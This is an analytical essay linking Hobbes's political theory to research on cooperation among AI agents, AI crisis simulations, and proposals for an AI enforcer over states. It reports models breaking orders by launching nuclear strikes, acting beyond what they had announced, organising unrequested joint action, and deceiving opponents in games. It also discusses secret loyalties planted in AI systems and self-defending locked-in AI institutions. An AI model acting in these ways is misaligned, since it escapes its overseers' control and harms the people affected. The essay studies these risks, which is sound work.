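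Software may also be hard to punish. Police can find a person who breaks an agreement because he has a body, whereas a program might copy itself to computers in another country and continue under a new name. This matters most for AI systems that don't act on behalf of a person or organization. If an AI system acts for a company, the injured party can pursue the company. Even a program that evades the police needs chips, electricity and usually money, all of which someone can take away.

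### Experiments with visible code

Until recently, few programs could make much use of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are better at interpreting code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, which would avoid the need for exact matches or proofs.

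*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models predict a program's behavior from its code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Newer models probably do better.

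That accuracy would be good enough for small stakes. Suppose two players cooperate whenever they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator like themselves, and each misjudges 12% of the time. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, they average 2.76, while someone who always defects against such a player averages 1.36. But if being exploited meant a loss of 40 instead of a payoff of 0, the two players would average about −1.5, and each would do better to always defect and get 1.36. The error rate could also be higher in a real conflict, because nobody had written the programs in this test to deceive the reader.

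Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds, and from the second stage on it could see its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents but did not score much better than them. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two kinds, but not many.

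The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common, and found that visible code did not reliably favour cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a grid game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

It is also unclear how much the visible code contributed to cooperation. The agents' programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Because every pair met repeatedly, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of their cooperation. A test in which the programs met only once would be closer to Tennenholtz's argument. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently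 defect in one-shot dilemmas when they cannot see each other's code.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave programs partial information about their opponents and varied how much they could see. Similarly, one company might be able to query another's model without seeing its weights. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable and made it more common after simulated evolution. The players were formal programs from a small, fixed set, not language models, but the result suggests that partial transparency can be useful.

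Glass's nine strategies were short documents in plain English rather than code. A language model read them in pairs and decided whether the first would split a sum of money with the second or keep it all. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. The two that ignored the other document, always sharing and always taking, came last.

Two of Glass's three highest-scoring strategies took from each other, even though each had access to the other's rule. One punished any strategy that shared with exploiters, including those that shared unconditionally. The other punished any strategy that would take from unconditional sharers, including the first. Both shared with their own copies and with the top scorer, which treated each strategy as that strategy would treat it. Glass wrote the strategies, and a separate model applied them as written, so his tournament does not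 test whether an AI system would follow a strategy it had published.

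## Experiments on cooperation among AI agents

Researchers have put AI agents into situations like Hobbes's state of nature, with or without an enforcer, and recorded how often they cooperate. In most of these experiments, the agents cannot read each other's code or make binding commitments. They can only make promises, remember what others did and sometimes punish them.

### A sovereign for learning programs

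In his Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) had four programs move around a board of 16 squares. A program claims each square it crosses and earns one point a turn for every square it holds. It earns 10 more points for entering another program's square, and the invaded program loses 25. Because an invasion takes more from the victim than it gives the invader, the programs' combined score is highest if none of them invades.

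The programs learned by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning. Each estimated the reward that every move would bring in every position, and corrected its estimates as it played. In three runs of 250,000 steps, their scores improved slowly and erratically, and they kept invading one another.

Long then added a sovereign. Once a round, the programs vote on whether to defer to it. If at least three of the four vote to defer, all of them must stay where they are and farm, and each receives a bonus. If the vote fails, those that voted to defer lose 10 points. He also let each program learn from the others' experiences as if they were its own. With all of these changes, invasions fell to zero.

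The result weakly supports Hobbes. The sovereign is a rule of the game rather than a player, so nobody can overthrow it and it has no interests of its own. It also gives a large bonus for deferring, 10 or 15 points (the thesis gives both figures), while four programs that divide the board equally each earn 4 points a turn from farming. Obeying therefore earns at least as much as invading. A real sovereign would have to take that bonus from its subjects. The comparison was also uneven, because the ordinary learners could vote and collect the bonus but did not use it to correct their estimates. Long never tested the vote, the bonus and the shared learning separately, so any one of them might have produced most of the peace.

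He also had trained programs play each other in pairs to find out which game their payoffs formed. It was an assurance game in about two-thirds of 15 runs, while in about a third, a program could gain by exploiting a cooperator. In the run he reports in full, mutual cooperation earned 0.459 points a step and mutual defection 0.455, so small random differences may have determined which game the payoffs formed.

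### Submission in *Artificial Leviathan*

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, used language models instead. (The first author is Gordon Dai, not the Wei Dai who proposed mergers between AI systems.) Nine agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, rob, trade or donate. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate. It could no longer refuse the robber anything, and the robber was supposed to protect it from the other agents.

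In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single superior, in one case after 21 days. The researchers then varied the set-up, and over 85 runs the agents behaved very differently once they had a common superior.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
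| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Much of this follows from the rules. Nobody can withdraw a concession, and a superior who concedes brings all his subordinates with him, so each concession permanently joins two groups. Eight concessions are enough to unite nine agents. Resistance also has to fall once everyone has a superior, because subordinates may not resist their superiors. The agents could punish someone only by robbing him, so the superior's protection existed mostly in what the researchers told them.

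The instructions also did much to cause the war at the beginning. Farming 10 units of land yields 5 units of food on average, five times what an agent eats, so hunger seldom forced anyone to steal. But the researchers told the agents that no ethical considerations restrained them, that glory mattered more than self-preservation and that they could get food by robbing.

Two variations are more informative than the main result. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to unite, and sometimes failed to, apparently because they forgot how often they had lost. In the other variation, Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable answers to make the agents more consistently rational, but the agents then only robbed and resisted. Peace therefore depended partly on how random the model's answers were, a factor with no obvious counterpart in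 Hobbes.

### Sharing a resource

Later experiments have mostly tested whether agents can restrain themselves without a sovereign. The starting point is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all copies of one model, share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Each month they decide how much to take, and they can discuss it with each other. They succeed if the resource lasts.

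Suppose the lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month. The five agents can then take 50 tonnes a month forever, or 10 each. If one takes 30 while the others take 10, only 30 tonnes remain, which grow to 60, and from then on each agent can take only 6 a month. The greedy agent gains 20 tonnes at first but loses 4 in every later month, so it comes out ahead only if fewer than five months remain. Over a longer period, even a selfish agent does better by holding back, provided the others do too.

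Most of the models failed to sustain the resource. The best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of its runs, and only the largest and most powerful models ever did so. Agents did better when they could talk to each other. Adding a newcomer that acted only to increase its own catch made the shares more unequal and sometimes caused cooperation to collapse.

The agents' failures seem to have come partly from poor foresight. In one variation, the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, and this helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could sustain the resource without this hint, while smaller ones needed it. This problem looks more like the short-sightedness some interpreters find in Hobbes than like the Foole's temptation, and it may disappear as models improve.

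### Paying to punish

A public goods game tests the temptation to free-ride more directly. Suppose four agents have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put into a pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps its tokens, it ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. An agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so it always earns the most by contributing nothing.

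If agents can also pay one token to take three from another agent, cancelling the free rider's gain of 12 tokens costs only 4, which is worthwhile if the free rider then contributes next time. But each of the other agents would prefer someone else to pay, so punishment becomes a second shared good they can free ride on. Hobbes's sovereign avoids this problem because he is responsible for punishing.

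*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had language models repeatedly play a game of this kind, in which they could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. OpenAI's o1 models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, cooperated poorly, while some models without this training kept their contributions high. People did better in the original experiment, which Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach reported in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). The subjects avoided the group with sanctions at first, but nearly all eventually joined it and cooperated.

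More capable models did better in GovSim and reasoning models did worse here, but the two results are compatible. An agent that thinks further ahead will see that emptying the lake hurts it too, and that a token it puts in the pot returns only 0.4 to it. Better reasoning should therefore help cooperation in an assurance game and hurt it in a prisoner's dilemma without a reliable punisher. The comparison is loose, though, because the o1 models differed from the others in more than how long they reasoned.

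Researchers have since tried other institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which studies self-government in a GovSim commons, cites experiments with sanctions, elected leaders and reputation. These experiments come closer to Hobbes's question than those that write a sovereign into the rules, at least where the agents can disobey.

### Simulated nuclear crises

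States have no sovereign above them, and several researchers have studied what AI systems would do in their place. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an earlier simulation in which every model tested escalated at first, although violent actions were less common than peaceful ones. A follow-up with 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes in violation of orders.

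Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate version with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

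According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out war happened only three times, and in two of those GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents turned into full war.

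Deadlines appeared to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six of eight. Restraint also fails in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players know which round is last. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

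On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements in 84% of cases, but 60% of its high-level actions went further than announced. Sorting turns by the action taken exaggerates this contrast, since a violent action leaves more room for a milder announcement. Still, the contrast suggests a problem for Hobbes's reply to the Foole, which relies on a person's record to show whether he is a safe ally, because a record of keeping small promises may reveal little about whether he will keep large ones.

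Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides sped up conflict, which seems too strong. His evidence is a game between two copies of Claude that trusted each other's announcements. They went nuclear on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other, and their game lasted the full 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility and went nuclear on the first turn.

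The design may have encouraged escalation. Payne scored every game as a win for one side, so no outcome counted as a success for both. The scoring therefore left out the bargaining range, the settlements both sides would prefer to war, which is what makes war puzzling. Models playing a rising power were told in the scenario that their opportunity might not come again, and they often argued that they had to act before it disappeared. Their argument resembles the logic of preventive war, but it may have come from the scenario's wording.

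The closest thing to a replication of Payne's experiment suggests the same conclusion. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed AI players into a border dispute and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not claim to know the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to identify it. If they are right about the role of objectives, a government that told its AI adviser to win would be adding a dominator to the crisis.

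### Why the results may not carry over

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve and has much less on how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model may therefore be repeating the literature when it seems to be judging a crisis. In some Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that plays tit for tat might likewise be copying the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, and might play differently in a dilemma it did not recognise.

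The way a crisis is presented can also affect models' choices. Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' choices in a simulated crisis between the United States and China shifted significantly when the scenario changed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which cites their work, asks whether the language of the prompt can make models more restrained, and notes that Payne ran all his games in English. A rate such as 95% therefore describes a model given particular instructions, and another ministry's instructions might produce a very different rate.

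Copies of one model are poor stand-ins for independent parties because they share the same habits and blind spots. GPT-5.2 looked fairly safe when it played itself, but other models learned that it would hold back and took advantage of it. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found something similar in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where OpenAI's models cooperated readily and did badly against hostile opponents, while Google's models exploited cooperators. Running the same model more often does not help, and League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. The 85 runs of *Artificial Leviathan* all used GPT-3.5-turbo under closely related rules, so they provide little evidence about how a society of agents from rival companies would behave.

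Nothing real is at stake in these games either. Human players in a wargame also risk nothing, but we can expect fear to make them more careful in a real crisis. We have less reason to expect this of AI systems. Hobbes counted on the fear of death to make people want peace, and an AI adviser would have no more reason to fear death in a real war than in a simulated one. It might still act differently in a real war if it had believed the simulation was a test.

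AI agents that fail to share a simulated lake may still be able to act together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents tested in July had organised joint action that no one had asked for. Most of these experiments count cooperation as success because they leave out people outside the game, whom cooperation could harm. In the real world, agents that cooperate well may sometimes be more dangerous to people than agents that cooperate badly.

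## An AI system as the enforcer over states

Inspectors might catch a great power breaking an agreement on AI, but nobody could punish it without accepting heavy losses. Hobbes would have put a common power over the parties, yet states have never found a person or institution that they would all trust with that much force. Some writers on AI suggest that rival states could build an AI system to serve as this power, give it enough weapons to defeat any of them, and have it enforce whatever terms they had agreed on.

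### The proposal

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the online forum LessWrong, develops this idea and credits it to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the risk of war when a rising state threatens to displace a dominant one. The post predicts that rapid AI progress will end the rivalry between states in one of two ways. One state might outgrow the others until they could no longer resist it. Or, if no state could be sure of winning, every state would do better to let AI systems negotiate a settlement in which states traded their hard power (chiefly armed force) for whatever they could get.

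An enforcer would remove the usual reason for a preventive war. In the two-period example, where one state's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.9, the other state attacked because it could not count on receiving the rest of its share later. An enforcer stronger than both could make the rising state hand over that share. Each state could also show the enforcer how strong it was without showing its rival, so fewer wars would start from one side misjudging the other's strength.

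The post mentions two precedents. The American states gave control of armed force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced rules. Neither closely resembles the case of nuclear-armed rivals. The European Union has no army. The American states had recently fought a war on the same side, and a civil war later settled whether they could leave.

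The proposal requires AI systems that can construct such a deal and that people trust enough to accept it. Conflicting aims would seldom prevent a deal, since even states that want incompatible things would rather draw lots, with odds that reflect their strength, than suffer the losses of a war. The post makes an exception for parties that value each other's losses for their own sake, but describes this case as fairly contrived. Hobbes might have found it less contrived, since he thought people enjoy having more than others. But mild spite leaves some room for agreement. In the earlier example, where each state would lose 0.1 by fighting, both preferred a deal to war if the first state's share was between 0.5 and 0.7. If each state counts a unit gained by its rival as half a unit lost to itself, the range shrinks to about 0.57 to 0.63. It disappears only if each state minds the other's gains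 as much as it values its own.

A more serious difficulty is that the parties would have the same trouble checking an enforcer as checking an AI auditor, and one side could secretly sabotage a system that both had trained. The post argues that the parties need only enough verification to prefer the deal to the alternative. According to the post, advanced systems will be able to produce more evidence than people can, for example by inspecting each other's weights or training a joint successor. That is possible, but those systems would still have to invent the methods.

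The post doesn't regard people's distrust of AI as a great obstacle either. By the time such a deal became possible, armies and economies would depend on AI, and the systems a leader already relied on would negotiate the deal and explain its advantages. However, a leader who has seen an AI system run supply lines well for years has learned little about how it would handle a one-time transfer of all his weapons.

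How much a state needs to trust an enforcer before accepting it depends on what the state expects to happen without an agreement. Suppose an honest enforcer is worth 3 to a state, a rigged one −4, and no agreement 1. The state should accept if it thinks the chance that the enforcer is honest is at least 5/7, or about 71%. If it expects to lose a war without an agreement, and values that outcome at −2, it should accept if the chance is at least about 29%. Fear would make a settlement more likely, but it would also make states accept an enforcer they thought was probably rigged.

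States might start with small agreements, first letting an AI system enforce a limit on chips and then giving it control over a few kinds of weapon. The post predicts that these would quickly grow into a comprehensive and permanent agreement, because states that could find acceptable terms would rather remove hard power from their rivalry forever than face another challenge later.

### A treaty enforcer or a world sovereign

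Such a settlement would create a singleton, a single agency above all others. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced on everybody else. Any of these could stop arms races that independent states could not. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security so discreetly that people hardly noticed it, and leave them to govern themselves in other respects.

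An enforcer could also have a much smaller task. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) starts from the same difficulty, that it is extremely hard to find or create an authority all the major powers would trust. It proposes a device, added to AI chips, that would act as a trusted third party between states. The device would check whether the chip's work complied with agreed rules and enforce those rules without exposing private information to the other side. It would need an enclosure that even a determined state could not tamper with.

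A device that blocks forbidden computations prevents breaches, so nobody has to punish them. This helps against states too powerful to punish and terrorists who don't care about punishment. It could also make an agreement more stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an agreement with verification alone might allow a state to defect suddenly, and would become dangerous if leading states thought this plausible. A state that expelled the inspectors could use every chip it owned for forbidden computations the next day. If the chips enforced the limit, the state would first have to defeat the devices or make other chips, which would give its rivals time to respond.

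Enforcement of this kind would leave armies, nuclear weapons and borders as they are. It might prevent a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 that depended on forbidden AI, but the enforcer would need its own weapons to make a state that had already risen hand over territory or money.

An enforcer with weapons might not keep to a narrow task. Hobbes argues in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, so the sovereign must judge what peace requires, including which doctrines people may teach. An AI system with orders to keep states disarmed would have reason to watch factories, laboratories and other AI projects, since any of them might produce a weapon that could defeat it. States could instead give it an exact list of permitted actions, but someone might invent a weapon that the list did not cover.

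### The covenant that creates the enforcer

If rival states could trust each other to hand over their weapons on schedule, they could probably trust each other to disarm and would hardly need an enforcer. Hobbes's account of the covenant that creates a sovereign has the same weakness. He describes two routes to sovereignty. In a commonwealth by institution, people agree among themselves to submit to a ruler because they fear one another. In a commonwealth by acquisition, they submit to a conqueror in exchange for their lives, because they fear him. Hobbes thought the sovereign had the same rights in both cases.

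The philosopher Jean Hampton defended the first route in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). She argued that choosing a ruler resembles the friends' choice between a film and a football match. People may disagree about who should rule, but they prefer any likely candidate to continued war. Once enough people support one candidate, the rest gain by joining them, so nobody has to keep a promise against his own interest. The ruler becomes powerful because people carry out his orders, above all orders to punish. He needs only enough obedient subjects to overpower any offender.

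Part of this applies to AI. Two governments that wanted peace might prefer any of several honest designs for an AI enforcer to having none, and could settle on whichever had the most support among other countries. But Hampton's ruler has many subjects of roughly equal strength, so in a town of 1,000 people he can send 999 against one. If two states held most of the world's military power, an enforcer that depended on their obedience could send little more than the victim's army against the offender.

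An AI system acting as the enforcer over states would need its own forces, which would make the choice of enforcer much harder to reverse. In Hampton's account, subjects can stop obeying a ruler and support someone else, but states that had given their weapons to an AI system might be unable to get them back. Choosing the system might still be a coordination problem, but states would also have to trust it enough to arm it.

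Hobbes thought of the state as a machine. In the introduction to *Leviathan* he calls it an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, with sovereignty as its soul, officials as its joints, and reward and punishment as its nerves. The political theorist David Runciman builds on this image in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that people began handing control to artificial agents long before computers, when they created modern states and corporations, which outlive their members and can do things no individual can. On this view, an AI enforcer would be less novel than it first appears. But Hobbes's machine is made of people, and soldiers or officials can refuse orders, whereas an AI system that operated its own weapons would not depend on their consent.

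Hampton's argument also assumes that people know roughly what they are choosing. If two governments had built their AI systems quickly and in secret, each would know far more about its own system than about the other's. A government that accepted the other's system as the enforcer might be submitting to a conqueror without knowing it, which is much worse than getting the less preferred outcome in a battle of the sexes game.

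*Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight. It argues that states will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, and that this uncertainty tempts them to strike early. A shared programme would also let each side's engineers see how the enforcer was built. But governments would have to start cooperating before they were frightened enough to think it necessary. They would also have to settle who opens up their programme first, a question that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

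States could make the handover less dangerous by doing it in stages. Suppose two equal states have 100 units of force each and each gives the enforcer 10 at a time. After one step, they have 90 each and the enforcer has 20. A state that attacked the other would then have 90 units against 110, so an honest enforcer would protect both sides almost from the start. If one state begins with 150 and the other with 50, and each hands over the same fraction, the enforcer and the weaker state cannot match the stronger one until both states have given up a third of their forces. Before that, nobody could stop the stronger state from changing its mind. Some capabilities also can't be handed over gradually. A state might surrender most of its missiles but secretly keep an AI system that could find all of its rival's submarines.

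These figures suggest that an enforcer by agreement is easiest to create between equals. If one state were far ahead, the result would look more like Hobbes's conquest, although weaker states might still bargain or make threats before the leader became unbeatable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state could reassure them, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for its AI systems' behaviour. But training does not always produce the specified behaviour, and states cannot yet reliably prove to one another that their systems comply. The paper also warns that if the United States could make binding commitments about its use of AI, adversaries might more easily coerce it into making them. An agreement among several countries might allow stronger guarantees than a single state could give.

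### War before the settlement

A commenter on the post *Freeing Thucydides* objects that as the stakes rise, states may find the risk of losing intolerable, so that the situation "ends in fire" before they sign an agreement. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also put more pressure on states to negotiate.

Pressure to negotiate helps only if it multiplies the chance of a settlement by more than it multiplies the chance of war. Suppose that each year brings a 2% chance of a settlement and a 1% chance of war. A settlement will come first two times out of three. If AI raises both chances to 10% a year, war is as likely as a settlement to come first, even though the yearly chance of a settlement is five times as high. The commenter asks for a reason to think that AI would improve coordination faster than it increased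 the danger, and the post does not give one.

The period just before the enforcer began operating might be especially dangerous. A state that seized the nearly finished system, or secretly changed its instructions, could rule the others. A state that suspected its rivals of doing so would have a strong reason to destroy the system first. Building the enforcer in several places under joint guard would reduce the temptation, though it would give each side more sites to watch. Bostrom notes that attempts to create a singleton by force could cause serious losses where others have significant power, and so could attempts to prevent one.

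### Whom the enforcer would serve

An enforcer might pass every test and still work for one side. *Here Are The Pathways* discusses secret loyalties, which are hidden objectives that somebody has given an AI system to benefit a particular party. Its main concern is that a small group could use such systems to seize power within a country. If an enforcer with most of the world's weapons had a secret loyalty, the party it served would gain power over every country at once. Proposed defences include audits that search for secret loyalties, protection against tampering with training data, and better security wherever training takes place.

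Rival states building a system together would have one advantage over a single company in finding hidden loyalties, since each side's engineers would be looking for the other's tricks. But an auditor could easily miss a loyalty that affected behaviour only in a rare crisis. The states could instead build two systems, one trusted by each, and require both to agree before using force. This would protect them against betrayal, but a system loyal to its maker could then block any punishment of that state, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto.

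Even an honest enforcer could uphold a bad agreement. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that if AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world's wealth among themselves and make the division permanent. Requiring legislatures to publish and approve the terms would make this harder, but it would offer little protection in countries whose legislatures do what the leader wants, or if the AI systems reached a deal within days while war seemed imminent. Small states that had no force to give up might also get very little from the agreement.

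The terms would depend on the date of signing. In the two-period example, a settlement reached before the shift in power would give the declining state between 65% and 75% of the total prize, since each side would compare it with fighting at once. If the two sides bargained only after the shift, the declining state could expect at most 20% of what was left. It would want to sign as soon as possible, while its rival would rather wait unless it feared an attack. This conflict over timing weakens the post's prediction that small agreements will quickly become comprehensive. Terms that allowed for future growth could help, but the two states would then have to agree on how fast each would grow.

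According to Bostrom, states have a reason to settle early, because a singleton they create before anyone has a decisive advantage could share the benefits more equally than one the eventual winner imposes.

### How long it could last

Rulers die, so Hobbes thought a state needed "an artificial eternity of life", by which he meant settled rules of succession. Without them, people would return to war each time a monarch died. He still believed that nothing mortals make can be immortal. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could bring an institution much closer to immortality than Hobbes expected, and that such an institution could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

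Human institutions change partly because new officials have different goals from their predecessors. An AI institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and correct copying errors almost perfectly. Its systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. To prevent this, the institution could restart a copy of the original system whenever it faced an important decision, tell it what it needed to know and follow its judgment. It could also ask several systems with different experience to vote. If each had an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong answer because its goals had drifted, a majority of five would be wrong about 0.9% of the time and a majority of eleven about 0.03%. Voting would not correct a mistake they had all inherited from the original.

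Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a very cautious institution could forbid any inquiry that might change its values, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy. It might need only enough surveillance of outsiders to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling parts of space beyond its reach. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the institution.

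They claim that this is feasible, not that people would choose it, and they assume that developers will have learned to give AI systems the intended goals. Nobody can be very confident about predictions over millions of years. But predicting that an enforcer would keep its position for 300 years requires much weaker assumptions, and that is long enough for a mistake in its design to affect ten generations.

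As under any world state, people under a bad singleton could not flee abroad or hope for help from a rival power. Bostrom adds that there would be no outside society doing better that could inspire reform. Hobbes's theory offers them little help, because his sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects and so cannot break one. Subjects keep the right to defend themselves, but that right would be of little use against an enforcer with nearly all the weapons.

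Rare errors would add up over such a long period. Suppose an enforcer watched ten powerful states and had a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly concluding that any given state was rearming. It would have a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake within a century. The accused state could appeal and recover if the enforcer had switched off some of its chips, but not if the enforcer had destroyed its government, which would leave nobody to compensate.

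The founders could reduce these dangers by allowing changes to the agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of particular people. Here, changes might require a unanimous decision by the governments that created the enforcer. No state could then lose its protection without consenting, but a state that benefited from an error could block its correction. A majority rule would make errors easier to correct but would also let the majority take away what a minority had received for disarming.

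An expiry date would have a different drawback. If one state's economy outgrew another's over 50 years while the enforcer prevented both from arming, the difference would begin to matter militarily as soon as the agreement lapsed. The weaker state would then face the kind of sudden shift of power that leads to preventive war. The parties could reduce this danger by negotiating a renewal decades in advance, while the enforcer could still hold them to it.

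## AI and bargaining among individuals

Neighbours live under a common power, yet they often fail to act on interests they share. Suppose a factory's smoke does £30 of damage a year to each of 1,000 households, and a filter costing £10,000 a year would stop it. Every household would be better off if each paid £10 a year towards the filter, but in most towns nobody would propose this.

### Why large groups fail, and Coase's remedy

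The economist Mancur Olson explained such failures in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a large group gets only a tiny share of the benefit from his own payment. In the example, £10 buys a thousandth of the filter, which is worth 3 pence to the household that pays. Members of a large group are also unlikely to notice whether any one of them has paid, and organising them costs more. A group may do better if one member has much more at stake than the others. A hotel that lost £12,000 a year to the smoke would buy the filter on its own, and the households would get clean air for free. Olson thought that large groups otherwise act mainly when someone compels their members or offers them something that outsiders can't have, such as a trade union's insurance.

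Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could settle such conflicts themselves if bargaining cost nothing and the law clearly defined their rights. If the households have a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter, because compensating them would cost £30,000. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the households will pay it to fit the filter. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it.

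Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. If negotiating cost each household £25 in time and trouble on top of its £10 contribution, it would have to spend £35 to avoid £30 of damage, so the smoke would continue. If an AI delegate could negotiate for £1, each household would spend £11 and come out £19 ahead.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out a political programme in which AI agents bargain on people's behalf. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that governments use blunt rules because officials can't know what quiet or clean air is worth to each person. A ban on diesel lorries, for example, blocks essential deliveries and frivolous trips alike. Under his alternative, if a family's child had asthma, their agent would charge lorries a high price to enter their street, and each lorry's agent would pay or choose another route. If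 a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price at once.

### What AI delegates would do

Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance mostly involve handling information. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to do much of this work at very low cost. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes tools for most stages of a deal.

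People have to find each other before they can bargain. Twelve families on different streets might all be willing to share the cost of a school minibus but never learn of one another. In Forethought's design, an AI system would, with permission, read a person's posts, searches and chat histories and draw up a private profile of what they want and can offer. It would then search a registry of such profiles and reveal just enough to show whether a match was worth exploring. Forethought does not claim to have solved the problem of who should be able to see this data. If too many people can see it, companies and governments can use it for surveillance, but if nobody can, criminals can use the registry to find accomplices.

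An AI agent also has to learn what its client wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that this is easier when the client is selling a house and cares mostly about price and speed than when he is buying one and may care about schools, noise, light and dozens of other things. The buyer may be unable to list them all, and the agent may misunderstand those he does list. The agent might also notice a pattern the buyer had not, such as that he keeps choosing houses near parks.

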